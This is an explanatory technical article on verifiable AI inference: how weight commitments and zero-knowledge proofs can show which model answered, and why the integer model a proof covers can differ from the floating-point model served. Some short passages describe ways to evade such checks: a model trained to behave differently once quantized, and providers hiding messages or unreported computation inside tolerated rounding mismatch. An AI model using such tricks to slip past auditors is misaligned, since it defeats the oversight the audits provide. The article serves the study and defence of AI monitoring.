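# Closing the gap between the AI model a cryptographic proof covers and the model that is served

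## Why does a cryptographic audit cover a different model from the one in production?

Verifiable inference is a set of methods that let outsiders check which AI model produced a given answer. Inference means running a trained model on an input. Users of most commercial language models send a prompt to a hosted service and get text back, but they can't see the model run. The developer keeps the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine what it writes, on its own servers because rivals could copy leaked weights and criminals could strip out the safeguards.

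Because of this secrecy, an evaluator may spend weeks testing a model for dangerous abilities but cannot confirm afterwards that users get the same model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* also describes the customer's problem, which is that a provider could route a request to a cheaper model and the reply would still look competent. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by an independent researcher, lists several such ways to save money, including using a smaller model when traffic is heavy, a copy with lower-precision numbers, a shorter context window or a reduced reasoning budget. If the provider does this rarely enough, the customer cannot detect any of these changes from the text.

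Substitution can undermine an audit even when the developer announces it. In 2026 several independent organisations tried to evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. The service refused some of their test prompts or routed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic's documentation also warned that Fable's behaviour would silently degrade if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models.

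Developers can already protect the test, but this does not show which model users are served afterwards. Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations inside a secure GPU enclave, an isolated computing environment. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argued in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that evidence of which version is running would let an auditor tell whether earlier evaluation results still apply.

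A cryptographic proof can supply that evidence without exposing the weights. But most proof systems cover an integer model, in which every step, including rounding, uses whole numbers, while production servers run the model in floating point, the approximate, decimal-like arithmetic of ordinary computers. The fidelity gap is the resulting difference in behaviour between the model a proof covers and the model that answers users.

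### Commitments and proofs

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that prevents the developer from changing them later without detection. The commitment relies mainly on a hash function, which condenses any amount of data into a short string. Changing a single weight changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second set of weights that produces the same one. The commitment hides the weights only if the developer designs it to.

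After the model answers a prompt, the developer, as the prover, produces a proof of a statement such as "the weights behind this commitment, applied to this prompt, yield this answer". The verifier, such as an auditor or a user, checks the proof. Soundness means that a false statement passes this check only with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true, so the weights stay secret. A system can have one property without the other. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint on a proof system for language models, reports a soundness error of 2^-103, but the system's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof exposes a few values, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct every weight.

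Checking a calculation can take much less computation than redoing it because the verifier can use a randomized test. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that AB = C for matrices A, B and C. The verifier picks a random vector r and compares C·r with A·(B·r), which takes three matrix-vector products instead of a full matrix multiplication. If any entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ, except with probability at most 1/p when the entries of r come from a number system with p elements. Practical systems use more elaborate versions of this test, in which the prover supplies the values that the verifier isn't allowed to see and ties them to the commitment.

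All such tests require exact equality. The random multipliers turn a tiny error into an arbitrary one, so a product that is correct to six decimal places is as likely to fail as one that is far off. An approximate computation therefore has to be restated exactly before a proof can cover it.

### Why proofs prefer whole numbers

The random test needs a number system in which sums and products are exact and division by anything except zero is always possible. Finite fields have both properties. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with sums and products wrapping around like hours on a clock. With p = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2 and 3 × 5 gives 1. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433, just under 2^31, so that each value fits in one machine word and the prover runs fast.

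Additions and multiplications take little computation in such a field, but almost everything else takes more, as Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) explain in another preprint, *Bits Under ZK-LLM*. Division shows why. With p = 7, 3 divided by 2 is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 wraps to 3. That answer is correct in the field but useless in a program that needs 1.5, or 2 after rounding.

To prove a rounding step, the prover therefore has to supply extra values. If the model divides 1,000 by 64 and rounds down, the prover supplies the quotient 15 and the remainder 40, and the proof checks that 15 × 64 + 40 = 1,000 and that the remainder is between 0 and 63. Without that range check, a dishonest prover could claim a quotient of 14 and a remainder of 104, and the equation would still hold. Range checks usually work by proving that the value appears in a lookup table, which is a fixed public list.

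Sums must also stay below p. A larger sum wraps around, and an equation that is false for ordinary whole numbers can then become true in the field, which would let a prover change the computation and still pass. Solberg calculates that a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 2^29, a quarter of p, and that the denominator of one common function can reach 2^30. Sable attaches bounds to every equation to keep both sides below p.

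That function is softmax, which turns a language model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model writes one token at a time. For each position, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, the main model on which Solberg tested Sable. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest score, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again for the next one.

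Softmax also appears inside each layer, where the model weighs earlier tokens against one another. Each layer uses normalization as well, which rescales a list of numbers by their typical size and needs an inverse square root. A finite field has no ordinary exponentials or square roots, so provers replace them with lookup tables. Sable's main table for the exponential has 2^23 entries, each a whole number from 0 to 1,024, so any finer precision is lost.

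Quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits, turns the rest of the model into whole numbers. In the basic form described by Yoon and colleagues, the developer gets a scale by dividing the largest magnitude in a block of numbers by 2^(b−1) − 1, where b is the number of bits, then divides each number by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. With 8 bits and a largest value of 2.54, the scale is 0.02, so 0.513 becomes 26, which stands for 0.52. Nearly all proof schemes poorly handle rules that change with the input, so developers tend to fix scales and tables in advance, using sample text, and to clip values outside the expected range.

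### Why floating point resists an exact statement

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary: a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so near 100 million the neighbouring numbers it can represent lie 8 apart. If a computer adds 1 to 10^8, the true result falls between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and the hardware rounds it back down. So the order of operations changes the answer:

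(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

Mathematically, both lines equal 1. BF16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually release their models, is even coarser. It has 8 significant binary digits, so between 1 and 2 its values are 1/128 apart. GPU kernels, the small programs that do the matrix arithmetic, commonly keep running totals in 32 bits and round the result to BF16 when they store it.

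Each entry of a matrix product in a large model is a sum of thousands of terms, which a GPU adds in parallel groups. The grouping affects rounding, and it depends on the chip, the software library and how many requests the server handles at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that results are usually bit-identical when all of these are fixed. The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't visibly change the output. But when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that token then becomes input for everything that follows. A model and a prompt therefore determine a single output only once someone has specified the order of every addition, down to the kernel.

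Even with the order fixed, floating-point arithmetic is awkward to prove. A single addition requires comparing two exponents, shifting one number to line up with the other, adding, shifting the result and rounding it, and the proof has to constrain each step. Adding two integers takes one field operation, as long as the total stays below p, so most builders of proof systems convert the model to integers first.

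### Three computations under one name

An audit can involve three different computations that the public knows by one product name. The original model is the floating-point model that the developer trained and released. The integer model is the one that the proof covers. The served model is the exact computation that answers users, including its weights, number formats, kernels, sampling rule and any hidden instructions that the provider adds before the user's prompt.

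Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta trained and published. The proof covers an integer model that Anthropic's researchers built, by Solberg's account, from a third party's 4-bit version of the weights. To measure the overhead of proving, they compared it with ordinary serving, running Maverick in an 8-bit floating-point format on eight GPUs. Meta's original, the integer model and the 8-bit version are all Llama 4 Maverick, but they may answer the same prompt differently. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) noted that a reply a server produces in floating point or by random sampling may differ from what the proof covers, since FlashProve's integer model always picks the same token for the same input.

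Solberg makes the same point about Sable, where the BF16 original "plays no role" in the statement the proof establishes. If an evaluator tested the original, there is no cryptographic link between the test results and the proof. Testing the integer model provides that link, but the evaluator still does not know what users get unless the provider serves that model.

The gap remains even when a provider already serves a quantized model. Software for ordinary 8-bit and 4-bit deployments typically still computes softmax and normalization in floating point, and may convert the stored integers back to floating point before multiplying them. Song's complaint about earlier proof systems, that "the surrogate is not what runs", applies to these deployments too.

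Other cryptographic methods have the same difficulty. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to one another, and homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that stays encrypted. Both commonly replace real numbers with fixed-point numbers, which are integers with an agreed scale. Yoon and colleagues expect much the same problems there, because these methods also often work over finite fields or similar structures.

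### Why a measured difference does not settle an audit

The obvious response is to measure the gap and accept it if it is small. Yoon and colleagues define the fidelity error of an integer model using d, a measure of how far apart two outputs are. The error is the average value of d between the original and integer models' outputs on the same prompt, taken over a chosen distribution of prompts. This is a sensible measure for a developer deciding whether its integer model is good enough to use.

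The average difference between the two models' outputs is much less useful to an auditor. Suppose the difference d is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for completely different ones, and averages 0.001. The models might differ very slightly on every prompt, or match perfectly on 999 prompts in 1,000 and disagree totally on the last. That last prompt could be a request for help with a weapon, which is the kind of prompt the audit was meant to cover. More testing narrows down the rate of such disagreements only slowly. If 10,000 random prompts turn up no serious disagreement, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but for a service with 100 million prompts a day, that still allows 30,000 disagreements daily. Even that limit holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and people who want to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately. A developer can also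 train a model to behave one way in floating point and another once quantized, and a test on ordinary prompts may never reveal the difference.

When the weights are secret, the developer normally runs both models to compare them. The auditor then has to trust that the floating-point model in the comparison was the one being served, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

An auditor also can't infer much from a single mismatch. Ticong's eWeek article, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 stored floating-point replies in the FlashProve tests matched the integer model's top-scoring token at every position. It adds that this shows incompatible arithmetic and does not establish that a provider swapped the model. Even rare disagreements make a complete match unlikely in a long reply. If two models agreed on 99% of tokens and their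 disagreements were independent, a 1,000-token reply would match throughout only about once in 23,000 tries. Real disagreements cluster, so this is a rough guide. An honest provider will often fail a strict check, and the failure looks the same as a dishonest provider's.

Loosening the check helps dishonest providers as well as honest ones. Cankaya is concerned with parties who comply with monitoring only where they are likely to get caught. Such parties could use any tolerated mismatch to hide a message in the model's output or run unreported computation, and blame the mismatch on rounding error.

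### Four ways to remove the gap

There are four routes to removing the gap instead of measuring it:

- The developer can serve the integer model itself, so that users get exactly the computation that the proof covers.
- The developer can keep floating point in production but commit to the weights and to every detail of the arithmetic, so that a later run reproduces the same bits.
- The prover can prove the floating-point computation directly, with every rounding step included.
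- The prover can prove a bound on how far the approximation may stray from the original, an idea to which Song's FlashProve-Next comes nearest with its limits on the rounding error of each operation.

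## What does a published commitment bind, and what does it leave open?

All four routes depend on the developer publishing a commitment before anyone tests the model. If the evaluator's proofs and the customer's proofs refer to the same published value, they concern the same weights. But the same weights can produce different text with a different rounding rule, system prompt or sampling seed, so the developer has to fix those as well.

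### Committing to the weights

Sable, Solberg's proof system, starts by encoding the weights with a Reed-Solomon code. It treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates that polynomial at twice as many points as there are coefficients. For example, if the weights are 3 and 5 and arithmetic is modulo 7, the polynomial is 3 + 5x, and its values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 1, 6 and 4. If the developer changes the second weight from 5 to 4, the values become 3, 0, 4 and 1. Three of the four differ, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point. Sable encodes up to 2^23 weights at a time into 2^24 values, and changing any one of those weights changes more than half of the values. Someone who checks a few values at random will therefore probably notice the change.

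The developer then hashes the encoded values in small groups and repeatedly hashes the results in pairs. This forms a Merkle tree, and the single hash at the top is its root. Sable stops before the root, at 128 hashes per tree, and condenses these hashes from all its weight trees into one short value, which the developer publishes.

To open the commitment at one position, the prover sends the group of values stored there and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier uses these to recompute the hashes up the tree, then compares the result with the published value. The largest trees have about 4 million groups, but the verifier needs only 15 neighbouring hashes to check one group.

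Opening the commitment connects the weights to the computation. The random test of a matrix product ends with a claim about a random mixture of the weights. The verifier can't compute this mixture because it doesn't have the weights, so the prover states its value. The prover then combines the encoded weights using random multipliers and repeatedly folds the result to half its length, until 32 values remain. The verifier opens the original commitment at 153 random positions, repeats the combining and folding there, and checks that its results match the prover's.

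The verifier isn't present while the prover works, so the positions come from a hash of everything the prover has already sent. A dishonest prover could keep changing its messages until it got convenient positions. To slow this down, Sable requires the prover to solve a puzzle that takes about 2^30 hash computations before each draw. By Solberg's analysis, a false claim survives each opening with a probability of at most about 0.72, or 2^-73 over 153 openings, and the puzzle lowers this to about 2^-103. Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers this exact combination of techniques, and the analysis joins several known results.

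Some systems use commitments that need a trusted setup, in which public parameters are generated from a secret number. Anyone who knows the secret may be able to open a commitment to false values. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a preprint on proving randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation, uses such a scheme. Its prototype generates its own test parameters, which is good enough for measuring speed, but a real service would need parameters from a ceremony in which several parties cooperate so that none of them learns the secret. Sable's commitment uses only hash functions and has no such secret.

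### What has to be fixed besides the weights

A statement in Sable contains the weight commitment, the prompt, the answer, a decoding policy and a nonce (a random number the client uses only once). The proof also depends on a digest (a hash) of every constant outside the weights. The table lists what a provider could change if the proof system fixed only the weights.

| What must be fixed | What a provider could do otherwise | How Sable fixes it |
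|---|---|---|
| Rounding rules, scales and lookup tables | Change how the model weighs earlier tokens without touching a weight | The digest covers every such constant |
| Tokenizer | Split the same text into different tokens | The client converts its own text into tokens |
| Hidden prompts | Add instructions that the user never sees | The client must receive the full sequence of tokens |
| Sampling rule | Use a different temperature, the setting that controls how often unlikely tokens appear | The policy includes the temperature |
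| Sampling seed | Redraw until the answer suits the provider | The client's nonce determines the seed |
| Stopping rule | Cut the answer short | The policy includes the stop tokens and the maximum length |

The rounding rules must allow exactly one result for each input. Solberg proves that Sable's constraints do this. Lim and Yong use constraints that accept a small range of results for each normalization step, and they have not proved that every result in the range leads to the same tokens. A provider might therefore be able to choose among several answers under a single commitment. Lim and Yong's software computes digests of the main weights and the activation scales. They say a registry would also have to fix the normalization parameters, the tokenizer version, the decoding policy and the version of the proving software.

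In Solberg's design, the registry publishes the weight commitment and the digest of constants when the developer releases the model. The server must never supply either value, because a server that supplies the digest also chooses the tables. It could, for example, use a flatter exponential table, which would make the model put less attention on the most relevant words, and every proof would still pass. Anyone can recompute both values for an open-weight model, but for a closed model someone other than the server has to vouch for them.

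Sampling needs a nonce from the client. Sable hashes the nonce with the weight commitment, the prompt and the policy to get a seed, then hashes the seed with each token's position to get a random number for that token. Suppose the model gives three tokens the whole-number weights 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024, which total 7,168. If the random number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is 0.7, then 0.7 × 7,168 rounds down to 5,017. The first token covers 0 to 4,095 and the second covers 4,096 to 6,143, so the server must choose the second and can't redraw.

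The server's operator could still influence the output by rejecting requests until the client retries with a nonce that leads to text the operator prefers. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only under an arrangement that obliges the server to answer. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it doesn't use the nonce.

FlashProve leaves more of this open, according to Solberg, whose system competes with it. FlashProve does not check sampling, and a reply that the server cuts short still passes as a shorter one. By default, each proof covers only one new token. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but it uses a looser test than greedy choice.

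Sable's verifier rejects any proof over a sequence with a hidden beginning, which would be difficult for many commercial services because companies often want to keep their system prompts confidential. Song's FlashProve-Next instead includes hidden prompts in the commitment, together with the tokenizer, the templates that format a conversation, the sampling rule and its secret key, and the stopping rule. A customer then can't read the system prompt but can tell that it is the same one the evaluator's proofs covered. Song's design also converts user text and control text into tokens separately, so users can't type text that the model would read as a control instruction.

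Search results and tool outputs that the server adds during a conversation are harder to cover. Solberg counts them as part of the prompt only if the client can check where they came from. Song's design can include them in a proof but does not show whether they are true.

### Using one commitment for the test and the service

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon. The developer publishes the weight commitment and the digest of constants. The evaluator sends its prompts with fresh nonces, receives an answer and a proof for each, checks the proofs against the published values and grades the answers. Its report gives both values and the decoding policy it tested. When a customer receives an answer with a proof, their software compares the proof with the values in the report. If they match and the proof passes, the answer is one the tested model gives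 under the tested rules. Sable's verifier makes this comparison first, so it rejects a proof for different weights before the compute-heavy steps.

Sable can also prove several answers together if the prompts have the same length. The verifier must see every prompt and answer in the batch, which is fine for an evaluator's own questions. Solberg warns against batching different customers' requests because it would leak their prompts to each other.

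Researchers proposed this use of commitments before anyone could apply it to large language models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) describes how a developer can keep a model's weights private and publish proofs that a model with those fixed weights achieved a stated score on a public dataset. With ZkAudit, introduced in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024), a developer commits to both the training data and the weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request a function of the data or the model, such as a check for copyrighted material, and the developer returns the result with a proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and recommendation systems.

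Infobae reports that Anthropic proposes similar uses for FlashProve. A company could show that it used a particular model for a safety analysis, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models.

The developer has to publish the commitment before the evaluator sends its questions. Otherwise the developer could train a version that does well on those questions and commit to that one. Lim and Yong measured a related weakness in their own system. Their prover commits to the intermediate results of a computation, and a random draw then decides which parts it must prove. If the draw depends only on the prover's commitments, a dishonest prover can commit, look at the draw and repeat this until the draw misses the false part. On GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. They therefore call for an authenticated service that records exactly one commitment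 per request before the draw.

A shared commitment also covers only one model, and a commercial service may use several. For instance, some evaluators' prompts to Claude Fable 5 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. If Anthropic had attached proofs to the answers, those from Opus 4.8 would have needed a second commitment. Song's first version leaves out text from other models, including summaries of hidden reasoning, and suggests a separate commitment for each such model. Evaluators would still need to know how the service chooses a model for each prompt, since that can determine whether a dangerous request reaches the model they tested.

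### Names, new versions and replayed answers

Lim and Yong point out that a commitment binds particular weights, not a marketing name. In their terms, a registrar links the name to the commitment. If the registrar also runs the model, someone else has to check the link. With closed weights, a developer could commit to a cheaper model, publish that commitment under the name of its best model, and produce valid proofs for every answer.

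This affects customers more than evaluators. An evaluator tests whatever model is behind the commitment, so the results hold whatever that model is called. But a customer who chose the product for the scores in its launch announcement could be misled, unless the developer proved those scores under the same commitment.

A developer could also commit to numbers that aren't valid weights. Sable's guarantee assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127, because larger numbers could make a sum wrap around. Anyone can check this for open weights. For closed weights, Solberg proposes that the developer prove once per release that all weights are in range. For Qwen2.5-32B, this proof would take about 33 billion table lookups, less than 5% of the number in a single proof of 16,384 tokens. Solberg has not built it.

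A new version of the model needs a new commitment and a new evaluation. The new commitment doesn't reveal whether the developer corrected a single number or retrained the model, so the evaluator must either repeat its tests or rely on the developer's description of the change. The more a commitment covers, the more often it has to be replaced. In Song's design, editing the hidden prompt would change the public identifier, and the old test results would no longer apply automatically. A commitment that leaves out the prompt would stay the same after the edit, but the model's behaviour could change without anyone outside the company knowing.

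Suppose a provider says it answered a question by running a model in floating point. Some hours later, the prover runs the integer version on the same prompt, gets the same text and proves that run. Lim and Yong note that this proof is no evidence that the earlier floating-point run took place. If the answer was just "yes", a model that uses much less compute could easily have produced it.

I think a customer who cares only about the text loses nothing here, because the text is exactly what the committed model gives.

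A proof of one answer gives an auditor little evidence about the thousands of unproved answers from the same floating-point servers. The served text and the proved text also often won't match, as with the 192 floating-point replies in the FlashProve tests, and the provider then has no proof of the answer it gave.

Song describes a similar limit in FlashProve-Next. Its proofs concern whether the provider holds a valid record of the computation and do not establish which GPU produced it or when. Song argues that providers can't save money by exploiting this, since recreating the record afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference. But the limit matters to anyone who wants to monitor how much computing a company does. Lim and Yong say that even when their system proves every part of a computation, the result does not prove how much physical computation took place.

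### How a commitment wears out

Opening a commitment reveals part of what is inside it. In the example with two weights, any two of the four encoded values are enough to recover both weights, because two points determine a line. Likewise, in Sable, any 2^23 of the 2^24 encoded values determine all the weights in a column.

Each Sable proof opens 153 of about 4.2 million groups of values at random positions, so later proofs reopen some groups. After T proofs, the expected share of groups that outsiders have seen is 1 − e^(−153T/2^22). This share reaches half at about 19,000 proofs, compared with about 13,700 if no openings repeated. Solberg's estimate comes from this calculation. A service that proved a million answers a day would pass 19,000 proofs in less than half an hour, although customers would have to pool their proofs to recover the weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current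 system only for models whose weights are already public.

A developer can hide the weights by mixing random numbers into the encoding. The small example could include a random third coefficient r, so that the developer encodes 3 + 5x + rx². A single value at any point other than x = 0 then reveals nothing about the weights, because every result is equally likely whatever the weights are. A second value reveals some information, and a third reveals everything. The developer therefore has to include enough random numbers to cover every value it will ever open, which limits how many values it can open while keeping the weights hidden.

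According to Solberg, FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, this is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with Help Net Security's figure of roughly 16 million. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and a client downloads 6.5 MB to use it. At the reported 110 tokens per second and 1,024 tokens per request, one GPU would take almost five years to use up the commitment, while 1,000 GPUs would take less than two days.

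Renewing the commitment complicates the link to the evaluation. The developer has to use new random numbers, so the new commitment would differ from the old one even though the weights are the same. The auditor would then need a proof that both commitments contain the same weights, or have to test the model again.

FlashProve-Next is meant to avoid this problem. It opens the commitment inside another zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees the opened values, and Song claims that the commitment can be reused indefinitely. But Song says there is not yet a complete argument that the newest, faster version of the prover is zero-knowledge.

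A system that hides a model's weights can still reveal information about the model. FlashProve reveals the architecture. Anthropic warns that proof generation time could leak information about the weights, and the prototype does not address this risk. Song also aims to conceal the number of layers, the number formats and the hidden prompts, but the current design still reveals the model's approximate dimensions.

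## How can the same integer model be both served and proven?

If a developer serves the integer model itself, every server has to get exactly the same result as the prover. The designer therefore has to specify every step, including how to round each number.

Integer-only inference began as a way to run neural networks efficiently on integer hardware. Benoit Jacob and colleagues published a method for it in 2018, and Sehoon Kim and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, an early language model, in 2021. Solberg's Sable takes the same approach, with no floating-point step between the prompt and the chosen token.

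### One layer in whole numbers

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers. For each token, the model keeps a row of 5,120 numbers called the residual stream, and each layer reads this row, computes two updates and adds them to it. Sable stores each entry as a 24-bit integer that counts units of 1/1,024, so 1.5 becomes 1,536. Entries can range from −8,192 to just under 8,192, and Sable sets any sum outside this range to the nearest limit.

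The layer first reduces the row to 8 bits. The server divides every entry by the smallest power of two that leaves them all between −127 and 127 after rounding. For a row containing 50,000, −3,000 and 120, dividing by 256 would turn the first entry into 195, which is too large. Dividing by 512 gives 98, −6 and 0, so the server uses 512 and records the exponent 9.

The third entry has become zero because one unusually large value made the scale too coarse for the small ones. Language models produce such outliers, so Solberg's conversion program builds a fixed random rotation into the weights. The rotation spreads the large values over many entries and wouldn't change the output of the floating-point model.

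Normalization comes next. The server sums the squares of the 8-bit entries, adds 1 so that the total can't be zero, and keeps the leading 15 or 16 bits. It looks up the inverse square root of that number in a table, multiplies each entry by it, and rounds back to 8 bits. It then includes the dropped power of two in the scale of the next step.

The layer then multiplies the row by a matrix of 8-bit weights. Each entry of the result is a dot product, which a small example can show in full. Take inputs (50, −127) and weights (3, 20):

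50 × 3 + (−127) × 20 = 150 − 2,540 = −2,390.

The running total, or accumulator, is exact because the server hasn't rounded anything yet. If the inputs count units of 1/64 and the weights count units of 1/256, the accumulator counts units of 1/16,384. To convert it to the residual stream's units of 1/1,024, the server divides by 16, which in binary is a shift by 4 bits. The quotient is −149.375, which rounds to −149. So the exact answer is about −0.1459 and the stored one is about −0.1455.

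The server rounds once per dot product, however many terms the product has. It can do this because all the inputs in a row share one scale and all the weights in a column share another, so the terms are in the same units. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the way a GPU groups the terms doesn't change it.

### Attention, activation and the choice of token

In attention, each token gets a query, a key and a value, which are lists of 128 integers. Their scales don't change with the input, so the server clips anything outside the 8-bit range. For example, the −149 above would become −127. The server then rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, using cosines and sines stored as integers.

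The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how relevant the other token is. To compute softmax on these scores, the server finds the highest score among the current token and the earlier ones, subtracts each score from it, and looks up the weight for each gap in a table. After a fixed scaling, gaps of 0, 1, 3 and 8 give weights of 1,024, 377, 51 and 0. Any token with a scaled gap above about 7.6 gets a weight of exactly zero. The server multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds the results, and divides by the sum of the weights using a table of reciprocals.

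In the second half of the layer, the server reduces and normalizes the row again and multiplies it by two weight matrices. It then applies the activation function SiLU, x/(1 + e^(−x)), to one of the two results, using a table of 32,769 entries that Sable substitutes for the function. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. For example, 2 becomes about 1.76 and −2 becomes about −0.24. The server multiplies the table's output by the other result entry by entry, reduces the products to 8 bits, multiplies them by a third matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream.

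The tables have to be the same everywhere. Solberg computed their entries in 64-bit floating point, then used 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry within 0.0001 of a rounding boundary. The tables therefore don't depend on the floating-point behavior of the machine that built them.

After the last layer, each token in the vocabulary has a whole-number score. In greedy decoding, the lowest-numbered token wins a tie. In the sampling example from the previous section, where the scaled random value was 5,017, the proof checks that 4,096 ≤ 5,017 < 6,144, a range that belongs only to the second token. Tokens less than about 1/8,192 as likely as the top one get a weight of zero, so the model never outputs them.

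The conversion program turns a BF16 model into this integer model in under four minutes on one GPU. It rounds the weights, then runs 1,024 tokens of English technical text to choose the fixed scales. Because the program uses floating point, repeating the conversion on other hardware may give a slightly different model in rare ties. The proof still works, because the published integer weights and constants define the model. But an outsider whose recomputed commitment doesn't match would have to find out whether a tie or a substitution was the cause.

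Solberg also built a serving engine that computes the integer function bit for bit and checked its tokens against a reference implementation. The engine does part of its integer arithmetic on the GPU's floating-point units. No rounding occurs as long as every partial sum stays below 2^24, because a 32-bit floating-point number can hold such integers exactly. The engine handles many requests at once and gives each the same result as if it were processed alone.

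### Why each step needs exactly one valid result

In the worked example, the proof has to accept −149 and reject everything else. The prover supplies the rounded result c, and the proof checks that

0 ≤ −2,390 + 8 − 16c < 16.

With c = −149 the middle expression equals 2, which passes. With −150 it equals 18, and with −148 it equals −14, so both fail. The 8, half of 16, makes the rule round to the nearest whole number.

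It also determines how ties are rounded. If the accumulator were −2,392, the quotient would be exactly −149.5. Sable rounds halves up, to −149. The usual floating-point rule rounds halves to the nearest even integer, which is −150. Either rule would be fine for users, but the server and the prover have to use the same one.

An error of one unit in one entry hardly affects the quality of the text. But the prover commits to about 600 billion values in a proof for a 16,384-token sequence through Qwen2.5-32B. If it could choose between two neighbouring results for even a small share of them, it could try combinations until two closely ranked tokens swapped places, and so steer the reply while every proof still passed.

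Besides fixing how numbers are rounded, the proof has to fix which power of two the prover divides by, which is less obvious. In the row of 50,000, −3,000 and 120, the prover could divide by 1,024 instead of 512 and get 49, −3 and 0. These are correctly rounded and fit in 8 bits, but the row has lost half its precision. The prover must therefore point to an entry that would not have fitted at the next smaller power of two. Here that entry is 50,000, since dividing it by 256 gives 195, which is too large.

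The proof must also check the highest attention score, because a prover that claimed too high a maximum would increase every gap and give more tokens a weight of zero. Sable's table for the exponential has no entries for negative gaps, so the claimed maximum can't be lower than any score. The proof also requires it to equal the score of an actual token at or before the current position, so it must be the true maximum.

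Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network, are another case. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Sable also covers, every layer has 128 blocks called experts, and each token goes to the 8 with the highest scores. If the eighth and ninth scores are equal, the token goes to the lower-numbered expert, and the proof enforces this rule as well.

Solberg argues step by step that the whole computation has a single result. The prompt and the committed weights fix the first step's input, and that step has only one valid output. That output is the input of the next step, and so on to the last token.

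### Why sums have to stay below the prime

Sable's prime p is 2,130,706,433, which equals 127 × 2^24 + 1. This form is convenient for fast provers, but it also makes some false divisions look correct.

Suppose a step divides 1,000 by 2^24 and rounds down. The quotient is 0 and the remainder is 1,000. A dishonest prover could claim a quotient of 127 and a remainder of 1,001 instead. Over ordinary whole numbers this is clearly false:

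127 × 2^24 + 1,001 = 2,130,707,433, which is p + 1,000.

In the field, p + 1,000 wraps around to 1,000, so the equation holds. The range checks also pass, because 1,001 is a valid remainder and 127 is a valid 8-bit number. The prover can therefore replace a 0 with 127, the largest value the format allows.

Sable prevents this by capping the shift in that step at 22 bits. The terms of the equation are then too small to add up to p. If two whole numbers differ by less than p and are equal in the field, they must also be equal as whole numbers. Many of Sable's bounds are close to p, and the largest fixed one is about 94% of p.

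The same limit also constrains the attention step. An attention weight can reach 1,024 and a value can reach 127, so a sum over 16,384 tokens could reach 1,024 × 127 × 16,384 = p − 1, leaving no room for anything else in the equation. Sable therefore sums blocks of 4,096 tokens, rounds each block's total, and adds the rounded totals.

Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, and Sable contained one during development. Some of its steps multiply by a power of two instead of dividing, and the system did not limit the inputs to those steps. The product of a large input could then exceed p, wrap around and land back in the permitted range. Solberg found such inputs with a randomized search and added a limit. In the WikiText-2 benchmark passages that Solberg examined, 1.7% of the rows in two of the layer's matrix products needed this multiplication, so the flaw lay in a part of the proof that ordinary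 prompts use.

Wrapping also affects how the proof counts table lookups. For each table entry, the prover states how many times the computation used it, and the proof compares these counts in the field. A value that isn't in the table should make the comparison fail, but if the computation used that value exactly p times, its count would wrap around to zero and the comparison would pass. A proof for 16,384 tokens covers about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Sable splits them into 726 groups of at most 2^30 and checks each group separately.

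Solberg supports these claims with written proofs and a test suite that feeds the verifier forged proofs. One forgery changes every token a small model generates, and the verifier would accept it if a single equation were four times larger. Solberg lists a machine-checked proof as future work.

### Prompts for which the function has no answer

The fixed scales and table sizes leave a few cases the integer function doesn't cover. For example, the input to the SiLU table must lie between −16,384 and 16,384, and some shifts must stay between −16 and 24 bits. If a prompt pushes a value outside these limits, the function has no result. An honest prover detects this and aborts, so the user gets no proven answer.

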